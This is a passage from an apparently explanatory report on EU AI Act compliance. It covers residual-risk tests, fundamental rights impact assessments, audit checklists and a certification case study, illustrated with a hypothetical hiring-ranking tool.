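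The objections therefore seem to hold against adding up harms to rights and offsetting them against benefits, but not against counting them. The vendor can report error rates for each group, compare them with those of the best available alternative, and explain why the remaining gap is necessary. It should not let faster hiring cancel out the 20 exclusions in a single score. Keeping the two separate is also prudent, because a green cell in the vendor's matrix would not show a court that the gap was necessary.

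### Proposed tests of acceptability

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", with regard to the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable, especially if regulators read it narrowly. A vendor can almost always run another test or collect more data, so it would never know when it had done enough. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and made the value judgements involved more explicit. They also wanted more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators.

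The final text of Article 9 covers "relevant" residual risks, where the proposal covered "any", and it applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. But providers must still reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. The article does not refer to cost-benefit analysis or require the provider to consult anyone.

The difference could decide what happens to the last 20 applicants. Suppose a redesign would cost the vendor €30,000 a year and spare 10 of them, or €3,000 per person. If the test is technical feasibility, the vendor must do the redesign. If the test is reasonableness, the vendor could argue, perhaps correctly, that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. However, the vendor would pay for the redesign while the applicants bear the harm, so the vendor could easily skew a cost-benefit analysis it did alone.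 Consultation and official guidance therefore look like the more valuable parts of what Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose, because a reasonableness test without them would mostly give the vendor more discretion.

Other writers want the public to have a larger role in the decision. Mantelero's *The AI Act* (2025) describes the law's approach to risk as a compromise between protecting rights and gaining the benefits of AI. It notes that legislators moved away from a broader approach centred on whether society accepts a use of AI. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argued that Article 9 itself should do more to settle the legal and political elements of risk management. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on proportionality, argues that further guidance and delegated acts are needed.

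The Act covers both exam marking and border control, so guidance for a particular use is more realistic than a uniform limit for every high-risk system. For hiring tools, the Commission could specify which groups a vendor must compare, how to express the gap between them, and how large a gap needs a written justification. The vendor would still make the first judgement, but it could no longer pick the description that makes the 20 exclusions look smallest. Without such guidance, the city may be the first outsider to judge those exclusions, since it must carry out its own FRIA before using the tool and can decide not to use it.

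## Fundamental rights impact assessments

The vendor can test the ranking tool, but it does not know who applies for the city's jobs or what the recruiters do with an application ranked 500th. The city's own fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 has to cover both. It concerns the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and less familiar rights such as the right to engage in work.

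### Who must carry out an assessment

Public bodies, and private entities that provide public services, must assess every Annex III system they use except those for critical infrastructure, according to the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. The Act's recitals give education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital that used the ranking tool to recruit nurses would probably need an FRIA too.

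For other companies, the duty depends on what the system is used for. A bank must assess a system that scores its borrowers' credit, but not one that ranks its job applicants. Systems that detect financial fraud do not count as credit scoring.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. For the ranking tool, they might look like this:

1. *The process.* The city describes at which stage of recruitment it uses the ranking, and what recruiters do with it.
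2. *Duration and frequency.* It plans to use the tool for every vacancy from January 2028, on about 40,000 applications a year.
3. *The people affected.* These are all applicants, and within them groups such as people over 55 or people with foreign diplomas.
4. *Specific risks of harm to those people.* The city works these out with the help of the information the vendor must supply, such as error rates by age.
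5. *Human oversight.* The city explains who checks the ranking and how, following the vendor's instructions.
6. *Measures if a risk materialises.* These include internal responsibilities and a complaints procedure.

The sixth element covers what the city does once something has gone wrong. Article 27 does not expressly require measures to reduce the risks beforehand, but in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) considers them an essential part of the assessment. The list also leaves out whether the city needs the tool, so the city could describe all six elements accurately without deciding whether ranking applicants by machine is justified.

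After the assessment, the city must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval. In similar cases, the city may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the vendor, and it must update its own if it considers that one of the elements has changed. For example, the fifth element would no longer be correct if the city cancelled the review of low-ranked applications. FRA, writing before the 2026 amendment, said that a summary of the findings must also go into the public EU database, except in areas such as policing and migration.

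### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

The city will probably also have to produce a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). EU data protection law requires one when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The original Act said only that the FRIA should "complement" the DPIA. Under the 2026 amendment, a deployer can now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and the template must allow for this.

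The change saves work but keeps the two duties separate. The city's DPIA will already describe what data the tool uses, how long the city keeps them and who can see them. It should also cover discrimination against applicants, at least in principle. But a DPIA concerns people whose data the city processes. Someone who does not apply because they expect a machine to reject them has given the city no data, although the tool may still affect their access to work. The same is true of the city's existing staff, who may have a right to information and consultation about a new recruitment system. If the city only copied its DPIA, it could easily miss both groups.

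### The official template

Deployers do not yet have a final template. The AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026, with a draft explanatory notice, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. FRA contributed to the draft, whose questions follow the six elements of Article 27. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems.

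Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the European Commission plans to offer it as an automated online tool. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, less than eleven months after the comment period ends. A large city can meet that deadline if it gathers the vendor's information in the meantime, but a small public body with no legal department may struggle to do so.

### Methods for reaching the answers

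The template determines how the city reports its assessment. It still has to work out the answers, and several voluntary methods can help.

The most developed academic model comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains the origin of the duty and proposes key elements of a template. The model rates each affected right separately. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the number of people exposed, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to undo it. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, adapts the method for EU-funded researchers in a note that is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes what appears to be the same method, with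 four levels of likelihood and severity and no numerical scores. It does not average across rights, which avoids one problem with scoring them, because mild effects on several rights cannot obscure a serious effect on another.

In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released similar software for free. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the software runs on an ordinary computer and rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

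The Dutch interior ministry published its fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA) in 2021, before the AI Act became law. It guides a discussion among lawyers, technical staff and managers. They first discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and the model, and then how staff will use the output. Finally, they consider each right the algorithm affects, including how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm achieves its aim, and whether a less intrusive method would also achieve it.

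The European non-profit law centre ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* for deployers under the AI Act, above all public authorities. The guide divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire, to which the NGO AlgorithmWatch contributed extensively.

HUDERIA has the broadest scope, covering effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted this non-binding method in November 2024. An initial analysis of the context helps the team decide how much further work a system needs, so a low-risk tool does not have to go through the whole procedure.

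Combined assessments start from data protection. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page document from Catalonia, has the organisation describe its project and AI system once for both purposes. The organisation then checks whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or both.

FRA's own report also has a short list of steps, which the table includes for comparison.

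| Method | Inputs | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantelero's model | System and context; rights at stake; expert judgement and participation | Plan and identify risks; rate them for each right; choose measures and rate again | A rating for each right, before and after measures |
| FRAIA | Reasons for using the algorithm; data and model; plans for use; a mixed team | Discuss why, what and how; then examine each affected right | A record of the discussion and a judgement on proportionality |
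| ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights | Deployer's information; human rights standards | Five phases, supported by a questionnaire | A completed questionnaire to support decisions on use |
| HUDERIA | Context, design and deployment of the system; views of stakeholders | Analyse the context; involve stakeholders; assess risks and impacts; plan mitigation | A mitigation plan, with later reviews |
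| *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* | Data processing; AI system; organisations involved | Establish which assessments are necessary; assess data protection and other rights | One file for both duties |
| FRA's steps | Purpose, technology, data and scale of use; a mixed team | Describe the system; identify people affected; assess and reduce effects on rights; judge the result | A decision on whether the interference is necessary and proportionate |

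The methods overlap considerably, and the city could combine them. FRAIA and FRA's steps best address whether the city should use the tool at all, a question missing from Article 27. FRA would have deployers compare the tool with non-AI alternatives. Mantelero's ratings are more useful once the city has decided in principle to go ahead and needs to know which risks to tackle first. The combined template avoids the most duplication, but organisations already concentrate on data protection, and a long form that starts there could reinforce that focus.

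### One row for the ranking tool

This is how the city might record the age gap in Mantelero's style, using the invented figures from the vendor's risk file.

| Right and people affected | Risk | Initial rating | Measures | Rating after measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination (Charter, Article 21): about 1,000 qualified applicants over 55 a year | The tool ranks some too low, causing 40 more wrongful rejections than the error rate for other applicants would | Likelihood medium, severity high | Recruiters review low-ranked applications; applicants learn about the ranking and can complain | Likelihood low, severity medium; 20 extra rejections remain |

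The initial likelihood is medium because the tool ranks every older applicant but adds only 4 percentage points to their probability of rejection. Severity is high because applicants who never learn their rank can hardly challenge it. The complaints procedure lowers severity by making errors easier to correct, and the review makes errors less likely to affect the decision.

A complete assessment needs many more rows. For hiring systems such as this one, FRA lists twelve rights that AI could affect, including freedom of religion, access to job placement services, and workers' right to information and consultation. Not all twelve will matter in every city, but the assessment should give a reason for each right it omits. FRA considers three subjects relevant to any system: privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to an effective remedy.

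### How organisations assess rights now

FRA's study is the best available evidence of what organisations did before the duty applied. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers conducted 38 interviews about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. Eighteen members of the public in the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden also took part in focus groups or short interviews.

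| Area | Interviews | Example of a system | The most obvious right at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Identifying an applicant's origin from their speech | Right to asylum: two providers saw no risk to it |
| Education | 6 | Assessing young children's reading | Right to education: nobody mentioned it |
| Employment | 7 | Ranking job applicants | Right to engage in work: nobody mentioned it |
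| Law enforcement | 6 | Estimating whether a complaint to the police is false | Presumption of innocence: nobody mentioned it |
| Public benefits | 9 | Classifying applicants' health for social insurance | Right to social security: nobody mentioned it |

None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's similar research in 2020, but organisations often dealt with discrimination informally. One provider of a hiring system held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. Another provider said its customers had not shown enough interest in rights to justify internal guidelines.

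The gaps in the last column reflect overlooked effects on rights, not just differences in wording. One provider of a dialect recognition system saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the system's evidence might influence the asylum decision. An expert pointed out that if the system fails to recognise a dialect, officials may presume that the applicant is lying. In education, several respondents accepted that their system could misjudge a child's reading, but none connected this with the child's right to education.

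Respondents relied heavily on human oversight to deal with such risks. Some thought a system was unlikely to harm rights if a person took the final decision. FRA disagrees, pointing to automation bias and to people's own biases. Other measures included replacing applicants' addresses, which can reveal social class, with their distance to the workplace. In most cases it was unclear why an organisation had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested its effect.

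The members of the public had mixed views of AI. Jobseekers saw benefits for recruiters and applicants, and some thought AI could reduce bias, but most also feared that it would reinforce existing discrimination. Parents worried about children who stutter or speak a dialect. In the discussions about police software, participants were most concerned about secrecy, and one asked how people could complain about a system they had never heard of. Nearly all of these concerns would fit under the third, fourth and sixth elements of an FRIA.

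### What providers and deployers asked for

Many respondents wanted a template, checklist or questionnaire. One compared it to the DPIA, which makes people think about the relevant questions. A deployer in education suggested an AI service that would interview staff and analyse their answers. Others wanted simpler support, such as a traffic-light rating for language models. Several people in education asked for training, because a risk assessment can be daunting for someone without legal or technical skills. Respondents in law enforcement, however, doubted that they needed a rights assessment at all.

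In employment, stakeholders mainly asked for help detecting bias. Organisations often lack the data they need, such as applicants' ethnic origin. One provider used nationality as a substitute but admitted it was a poor one. The 2026 amendment gives deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, which may help. But it does not settle which measure of bias to use, and one deployer complained that ten other metrics could give ten different results.

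The study included too few interviews to represent all providers and deployers, and FRA does not compare countries because the systems differed from country to country. To protect anonymity, FRA gives few details of individual systems, so outsiders cannot check the respondents' views against the software. The interviews also took place soon after the Act's adoption, before anyone had a legal duty or an official template to follow.

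FRA also had difficulty finding people willing to talk, possibly because of distrust and legal uncertainty. Those who agreed may well have thought more about rights than those who declined, which would make the results look better than normal practice. The interviews could also understate attention to rights, since someone can forget to name a right in an interview and still take it seriously at work. The exact share of organisations with a given gap is therefore unknown, but a failure that recurs across all five areas is hard to dismiss.

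### Whether the assessment becomes form-filling

Critics fear that deployers will complete the template, file it and carry on as before. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper calling for public participation in FRIAs, objects to the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The wording of Article 27 gives the critics some support, because it requires mostly descriptions, the deployer assesses itself, and no authority has to approve the result. An automated form could make it even easier to give the same answers for every system.

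One deployer interviewed by FRA, which used AI in employment, had measured its system's bias by gender and age. Staff became more aware of the issue, but no new process, measure or policy followed. Another deployer used software to assess prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending. It reported that two audits had found no bias, but an expert told FRA that the system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. FRA does not establish who was right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a favourable audit as conclusive.

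There is also evidence in favour of a form. The most common failure in the study was overlooking a right, and a list of rights with examples from hiring or schools can correct that with little effort. One expert's company asks about 50 rights but saves time by first excluding those that are irrelevant to the system's purpose and context. Clients also order a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk, so at least some organisations find the exercise useful even when the law does not require it.

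A form helps less with the parts of an assessment that require judgement. FRA reports that some government organisations in a Dutch pilot of FRAIA lacked the expertise to carry it out. It recommends teams with legal, technical and social knowledge, and consultation with experts and the people affected. Article 27 does not require participation, but the Act's recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders, and *Proposing PaFRIA* builds on that suggestion with a participatory procedure for deployers. The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute aims to make the FRIA part of how an organisation governs its systems instead of a formal exercise, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

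FRA also concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money, staff and knowledge of fundamental rights. This is plausible, since a deployer that expects questions has a reason to write down more than the minimum. The evidence is still limited, consisting mostly of interviews and a pilot, and neither compares what happened to people under systems with and without an FRIA. The AI Office's test of the draft template could add to this evidence if the Office gave the same system to several teams and compared their answers.

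Timing may matter as much as the choice of method. The law lets the city wait until just before first use, but by then it will usually have signed a contract and have little power to demand changes. If it starts before the purchase, it can ask the vendor for error rates by age, discuss them with an organisation for older workers, and write a maximum gap between age groups into the contract. It can also decide in advance how large a gap would make it stop using the tool. The sixth element would then contain a rule that the recruitment office has to follow and the authority could check.

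## Checklists and audit catalogues

An authority could check the city's limit on the age gap because the city would have chosen a number in advance. Few of the AI Act's own requirements include such a number. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether a hiring tool is accurate enough. Since 2019, several groups have written checklists and audit catalogues that break such broad duties, or the ethical principles behind them, into items small enough to check.

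### From a duty to a verdict

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether the ranking tool is accurate enough. The work takes five steps:

1. *Requirement.* The tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. *Sub-requirement.* It must be accurate for older applicants as well as for younger ones.
3. *Criterion.* The wrongful rejection rate for qualified applicants over 55 may exceed the rate for others by at most 2 percentage points.
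4. *Evidence.* The vendor runs the tool on past applications that experienced recruiters have already assessed, and records both rates.
5. *Verdict.* The rates are 12% and 8%, so the gap is 4 points and the tool fails.

The Act supplies the first step, and the catalogues help mainly with the second and fourth. The 2-point limit in the third step is hypothetical, and the same tool would pass with a 5-point limit.

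*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides methods of gathering evidence into controls and tests. A control is a procedure, document or safeguard, such as a written rule that recruiters must review low-ranked applications. A test is an experiment on the system, such as measuring the two error rates. *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, a German research centre, similarly distinguishes process testing from product testing. The article notes that process testing assumes that good processes lead to good AI.

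That assumption is plausible but can fail, for example if the city has the written rule but no staff to follow it. Test results also have a limit, since they hold only for the version and data that the vendor tested. An auditor who wants to know whether the tool will treat older applicants fairly next year needs both the written rule and the test results.

### The expert group's questions

The European checklists go back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

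- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves
- safe systems that work reliably and withstand attacks
- protection of personal data and control over data quality
- openness about how a system works and what it can do
- fair treatment of all groups, including access for disabled people
- attention to the effects on society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the system and its results

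The guidelines included a draft list of questions, which the Commission tested with companies and others in the second half of 2019, partly through fifty in-depth interviews. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020 for organisations to use on their own systems.

Some of its questions go further than the Act. The group asks developers whether they considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether they discussed the choice with the people affected, such as representatives of elderly or disabled people. It also asks whether they have a procedure for results with a low confidence score, and whether independent third parties could audit the system.

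ALTAI covers only the first two of the five steps. It has no pass marks, seldom specifies what evidence would support an answer, and lets organisations drop or add questions. The ranking tool's vendor could truthfully answer that it monitors and documents accuracy, even if the documents show that the tool is inaccurate. The High-Level Expert Group on AI states in its disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

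In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) draw on their experience of guiding several AI teams through the more than one hundred questions in the list, known as ALTAI. They considered it a good core for an assessment but found three things missing: an analysis of who is affected, a map of how data move through the system, and a way to turn answers into concrete risks and countermeasures. ALTAI's automatic recommendations include "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which doesn't specify what a team should do. For a facial recognition system, Gavornik and colleagues instead recorded specific risks and matched each with a countermeasure. For example, they matched the risk that people have no way to avoid identification with a separate entrance without cameras. The paper is an opinion piece based on experience and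 does not measure how much the additions improve an assessment.

### capAI and the Fraunhofer catalogue

Two later methods add the missing steps. One is *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, March 2022), a procedure for providers who would have to do their own conformity assessment under the proposed Act. The legal article *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) names it as one of the few earlier works to look closely at such procedures.

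Its core is an internal protocol with 40 items covering a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Each item specifies the supporting information and who must provide it. For item 23, for example, a data scientist describes how the model performs on extreme values and protected attributes such as age. A second document contains the entries for the EU database, and an optional third is a public scorecard.

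Under item 8, the project manager defines performance criteria before development begins. Floridi and colleagues insist on this order because teams under pressure may otherwise see the results first and then argue that they are good enough. Items 20, 26 and 31 call for checking the model against the criteria in training, testing and real use, respectively. But the procedure does not supply the criteria, and the project manager who sets them also confirms, under items 20 and 26, that the model meets them.

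The public scorecard contains even less information about performance. It covers the system's purpose, the organisation's values, the data and the person responsible, and the scorecard's designers suggest adding an overall risk score. In their example, a fictional company lists fairness among its values and discloses that its shopping recommender uses gender and age. If the ranking tool had such a scorecard, the city would learn that the vendor values fairness but not that the error rates are 12% and 8%.

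The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published its catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, in German in July 2021, slightly before capAI, and in English in January 2023. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) found that existing guidelines described requirements too abstractly, so they wrote the catalogue for developers and outside assessors. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

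An assessor first describes the system and rates how much protection each dimension needs. The catalogue splits each dimension into risk areas. Reliability, for example, has separate areas for normal operation, robustness, catching the model's errors, uncertainty, and changes over time. In each area the assessor analyses the risk, sets objectives and criteria, and records the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and day-to-day operation. The assessor then judges each area, then each dimension, and finally the whole system.

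The catalogue covers the full chain from requirement to verdict, but it has no dimension for society and the environment, which ALTAI does cover. It also leaves the user to set the required level of quality because, as Poretschkin and colleagues explain, software that analyses job applications needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies. In a self-assessment, however, the person who chooses the required accuracy works for the provider.

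### A mapping from the Act to individual checks

ALTAI, capAI and the Fraunhofer catalogue all predate the final Act. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues, from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, published a mapping based on the adopted text. They used the expert group's seven requirements as headings and added four that the Act spells out in more detail: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided the eleven into 48 sub-requirements and assigned 66 checks to them, drawing on international standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and research papers.

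Each check is either a control or a test. It also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The table shows three of the checks, with examples from the ranking tool.

| Check and requirement | Type | Target | What the assessor verifies | In the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override (human oversight) | Control | Processes, final product | An operator can take control at any time | A recruiter can move an applicant up the list |
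| Model calibration (robustness) | Test | Model | Confidence scores match the model's performance | About 80% of the applicants it rates as 80% likely to be suitable really are |
| Protected-class fairness metrics (fairness) | Test | Data, model, processes | The provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups | The vendor compares error rates by age |

The mapping helps vendors plan, because it shows which legal duties they have no evidence for. It also gives engineers and lawyers a common vocabulary. It is presented as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, and some of its checks come from sources other than the Act. The check for an independent ethics committee, for example, comes from a UNESCO recommendation, so a vendor without such a committee has not necessarily broken the law.

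Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. This partly reflects the Act, since Schnitzer and colleagues found that most of its requirements for high-risk systems call for a process or a document. Human oversight is the most lopsided area, with seven controls and no tests. An assessor would check that recruiters can override the ranking, but not whether they do. Checking that would take an experiment, such as placing some strong applications near the bottom of the list and counting how many the recruiters still select.

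Even some of the 13 tests establish only that the provider tested something. As worded, for example, the fairness check in the table lets the provider pass by comparing its error rates, whatever the comparison shows. The mapping links requirements to evidence but sets no thresholds for deciding whether the evidence meets them.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system at Scania, the Swedish truck maker. The system monitors the internal network of a connected vehicle and uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks. Some entries describe completed work, such as testing the system with synthetic attacks and running early models under heavy simulated traffic. Low-confidence alerts go to a person for verification. Other entries read like tasks still to be done, such as making sure the system has a simpler fallback mode.

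The case shows that the checks can be made specific to an unusual product, but the published table contains no scores or verdicts. The table also omits societal and environmental well-being, and a few entries depart from the original check. Under calibration, it reports that performance figures come with confidence intervals, which express uncertainty about a measurement but do not show whether the model's confidence scores are right. Under bias in the data, it reports a balance between kinds of attack, which makes sense for an intrusion detector but has little to do with discrimination against people.

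### Certifying an emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes a smaller project that did reach a verdict. The team assessed a system with the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved the system and assessed it again. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a camera reads the viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's emotions. Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so the legal stakes are higher than they might seem for an art installation.

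The team had assessed the original software before, but could only list its faults because its makers had stopped developing it. This time they rebuilt the model from its documentation and used it as a baseline. The model classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The team then designed a larger model, added a third set of photographs, simulated poor lighting and head coverings, and labelled the images by gender, race and age.

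| Measure | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Images before augmentation | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Mean confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (0 means complete certainty; 1.39 is the maximum for four emotions) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model meets the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, the only two of the six dimensions they assessed. Their first analysis had also found a medium risk in other dimensions, but they lacked the time to examine them and were mainly interested in how certification works.

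For reliability, the minimum accuracy was 60%. The improved model reached 68%, up from 53.9%, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 53.9% comes from validation images in two datasets, and the 68% comes from test images in a different mix, in which the team had also halved the number of calm faces.

In the fairness assessment, accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men. The largest gap between racial groups was just under 8 points. The team called both gaps acceptable. Accuracy exceeded 68% for people under 70 but was 45.6% for those aged 70 and over, and the system still passed. The team explained that it could not find more photographs of old people and that they were not the installation's main audience. It added that in other settings the gap would have to be closed before certification.

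The assessment improved the system. Before the assessment, nobody could have known about the age gap, because the images had no age labels. Autischer and colleagues found that documentation took little extra work when they worked through the catalogue during development. They acknowledge that the assessment does not establish compliance with the Act, which has its own procedures.

### When higher confidence is not better

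If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The baseline's confidence scores were far too low. They averaged 27%, barely above the 25% that would result from treating all four emotions as equally likely, but the baseline was right 54% of the time. The improved model was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 68%.

Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence and lower entropy as better reliability. This is partly right, because nearly equal scores for every emotion cannot help anyone tell firm answers from doubtful ones, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy shrank from about 27 points to about 10. But higher confidence is not an improvement in itself. A model that always reported 100% confidence would have zero entropy, the best possible score by that measure, and could still misclassify a third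 of the faces.

When people use confidence scores to decide what to check, it matters whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. ALTAI's question about low-confidence results and Scania's human verification both rely on low-confidence answers being the most likely to be wrong. An underconfident model gives people too many cases to check, while an overconfident one lets mistakes through unchecked. The paper does not break confidence down by age, but if the emotion model was as confident about people over 70 as about everyone else, its mean confidence for them was about 33 points too high.

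The Fraunhofer catalogue has a risk area for uncertainty, so the assessors looked at the right property. But they had no criterion that compared confidence with accuracy, as the calibration check in Buscemi and colleagues' mapping does. A proper check would also compare the two at each level of confidence, since errors can cancel out in an average.

### Who sets the pass mark

The verdict on accuracy depended on the 60% threshold, but Autischer and colleagues do not say why or when they chose it. With any threshold between 54% and 68%, the baseline would have failed and the improved model would have passed. The next table applies other criteria to the same results, of which only the first is from the paper.

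| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of at least 60% | 68.2% | Pass |
| Overall accuracy of at least 70% | 68.2% | Fail |
| Accuracy of at least 60% in every age group | 45.6% for people aged 70 and over | Fail |
| At most 10 points between racial groups | 7.9 points | Pass |
| At most 10 points between age groups | More than 22 points | Fail |
| Mean confidence within 5 points of accuracy | 10.5 points too high | Fail |

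The lenient limit is defensible because the viewer only sees a different scene if the installation misreads a face. There is also no sign that the team picked the figure to get the result it wanted. It published its code and the weak result for old people, which is more than most vendors would do. But a commercial provider with more money at stake could follow the same procedure, choose its criteria after seeing the results, and publish only that the system passed.

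Article 9 guards against part of this by requiring providers to set their thresholds before testing. But providers can still set low thresholds, or apply them only to the average, which errors in a small group barely affect.

An outside assessor may not solve the problem. Two of the three people who certified the emotion model work at Know Center, an Austrian research company that also awards a private seal for trustworthy AI. Its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026), in force since April, sets criteria for the seal, such as "predictable and robust" behaviour in safety-critical systems, but gives no figures for them. Know Center does the first assessment itself, during research or prototype development, and keeps discretion over the verdict. The applicant then monitors its own system. It must submit a monitoring plan, confirm that the monitoring takes place and keep the results for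 five years. The seal is valid for 24 months.

A seal for many kinds of product can hardly avoid flexible criteria. But two products with the same seal may then have met quite different standards, and the buyer cannot tell. The city would learn more from a one-page list of the ranking tool's criteria than from a seal or a completed catalogue. The list would give the date and reason for each criterion, and the tool's results by age group.

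### What documents leave out

An auditor who only reads documents can learn only what someone thought to measure and wrote down. The team first assessed the emotion software from documents, which reported its accuracy, and that looked tolerable. The team found the very low confidence scores only when it ran the rebuilt model.

The information needed for an audit has often not been written down. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a review of obstacles to auditing, reports that developers tend to regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once. Auditors also lack standard tools and metrics. The review adds that outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because companies seldom share the results.

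Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) ran into the same obstacles in practice in an earlier study, *Pragmatic auditing*. They designed an audit procedure while the Act was still a proposal and tried it on two systems. They borrowed the planning, fieldwork and reporting phases from audits of ordinary information systems. They sorted ALTAI's questions by stage of development so that an auditor could pick out those relevant to, say, the user interface. They also distinguished what developers disclose, such as data sheets, from what auditors can examine for themselves with access to the system.

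In the first pilot, a manufacturer's software recommended settings for a safety-relevant mechanical component, and engineers chose from a ranked list. The product was almost ready for sale, and the auditors could no longer get the development data or some of the models. They found that the interface did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were. The auditors proposed recording which option the engineers chose and sometimes shuffling the order, to see whether engineers relied too much on the ranking. The city could do the same with its recruiters. If they still mostly interviewed whoever was at the top of a shuffled list, the human oversight described in the vendor's file would be largely ineffective.

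The second pilot could not be a full audit because GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises, was still a research project and its developers had not yet produced enough records. GARMI analyses the patient's face and stops the exercise if the patient seems to be in pain. This is a different task from RIOT's, and the study gives no accuracy figures for it. But a model as inaccurate on old faces as RIOT's would be dangerous, because the robot might continue the exercise while the patient was in pain. A provider that reused an art installation's certificate for such a product would be relying on a pass mark chosen for different users.

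Benbouzid and colleagues marked on a diagram which stages of development they had audited, which they had left out, and where records were missing. They call the result "audit coverage". The idea is simple and could be used in certificates. RIOT's certificate, for example, would show coverage of two dimensions out of six.

They also warn that audits depend heavily on specifications from the organisation being audited, which can create blind spots. One remedy they discuss is to have developers argue in writing why their system is good enough to use, so that the auditor can challenge the argument and its assumptions. Another is for auditors to devise their own tests. This makes audits harder to compare, since two auditors may test different things, but an auditor who only repeats the vendor's tests is unlikely to find anything the vendor has missed.

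## Testing accuracy, bias and robustness

Auditors who design their own tests have to decide what to measure, how many cases to use and what result counts as a failure. The AI Act does not specify any of these, although two of its articles make testing unavoidable.

### What Articles 10 and 15 ask for

Article 10 of the text published by the European Commission requires providers to look for biases in their data and to use data sets with "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the system will be used. A provider can meet the second requirement by combining several data sets. For systems that do not learn from data, such as hand-written expert systems, the article covers only the test data.

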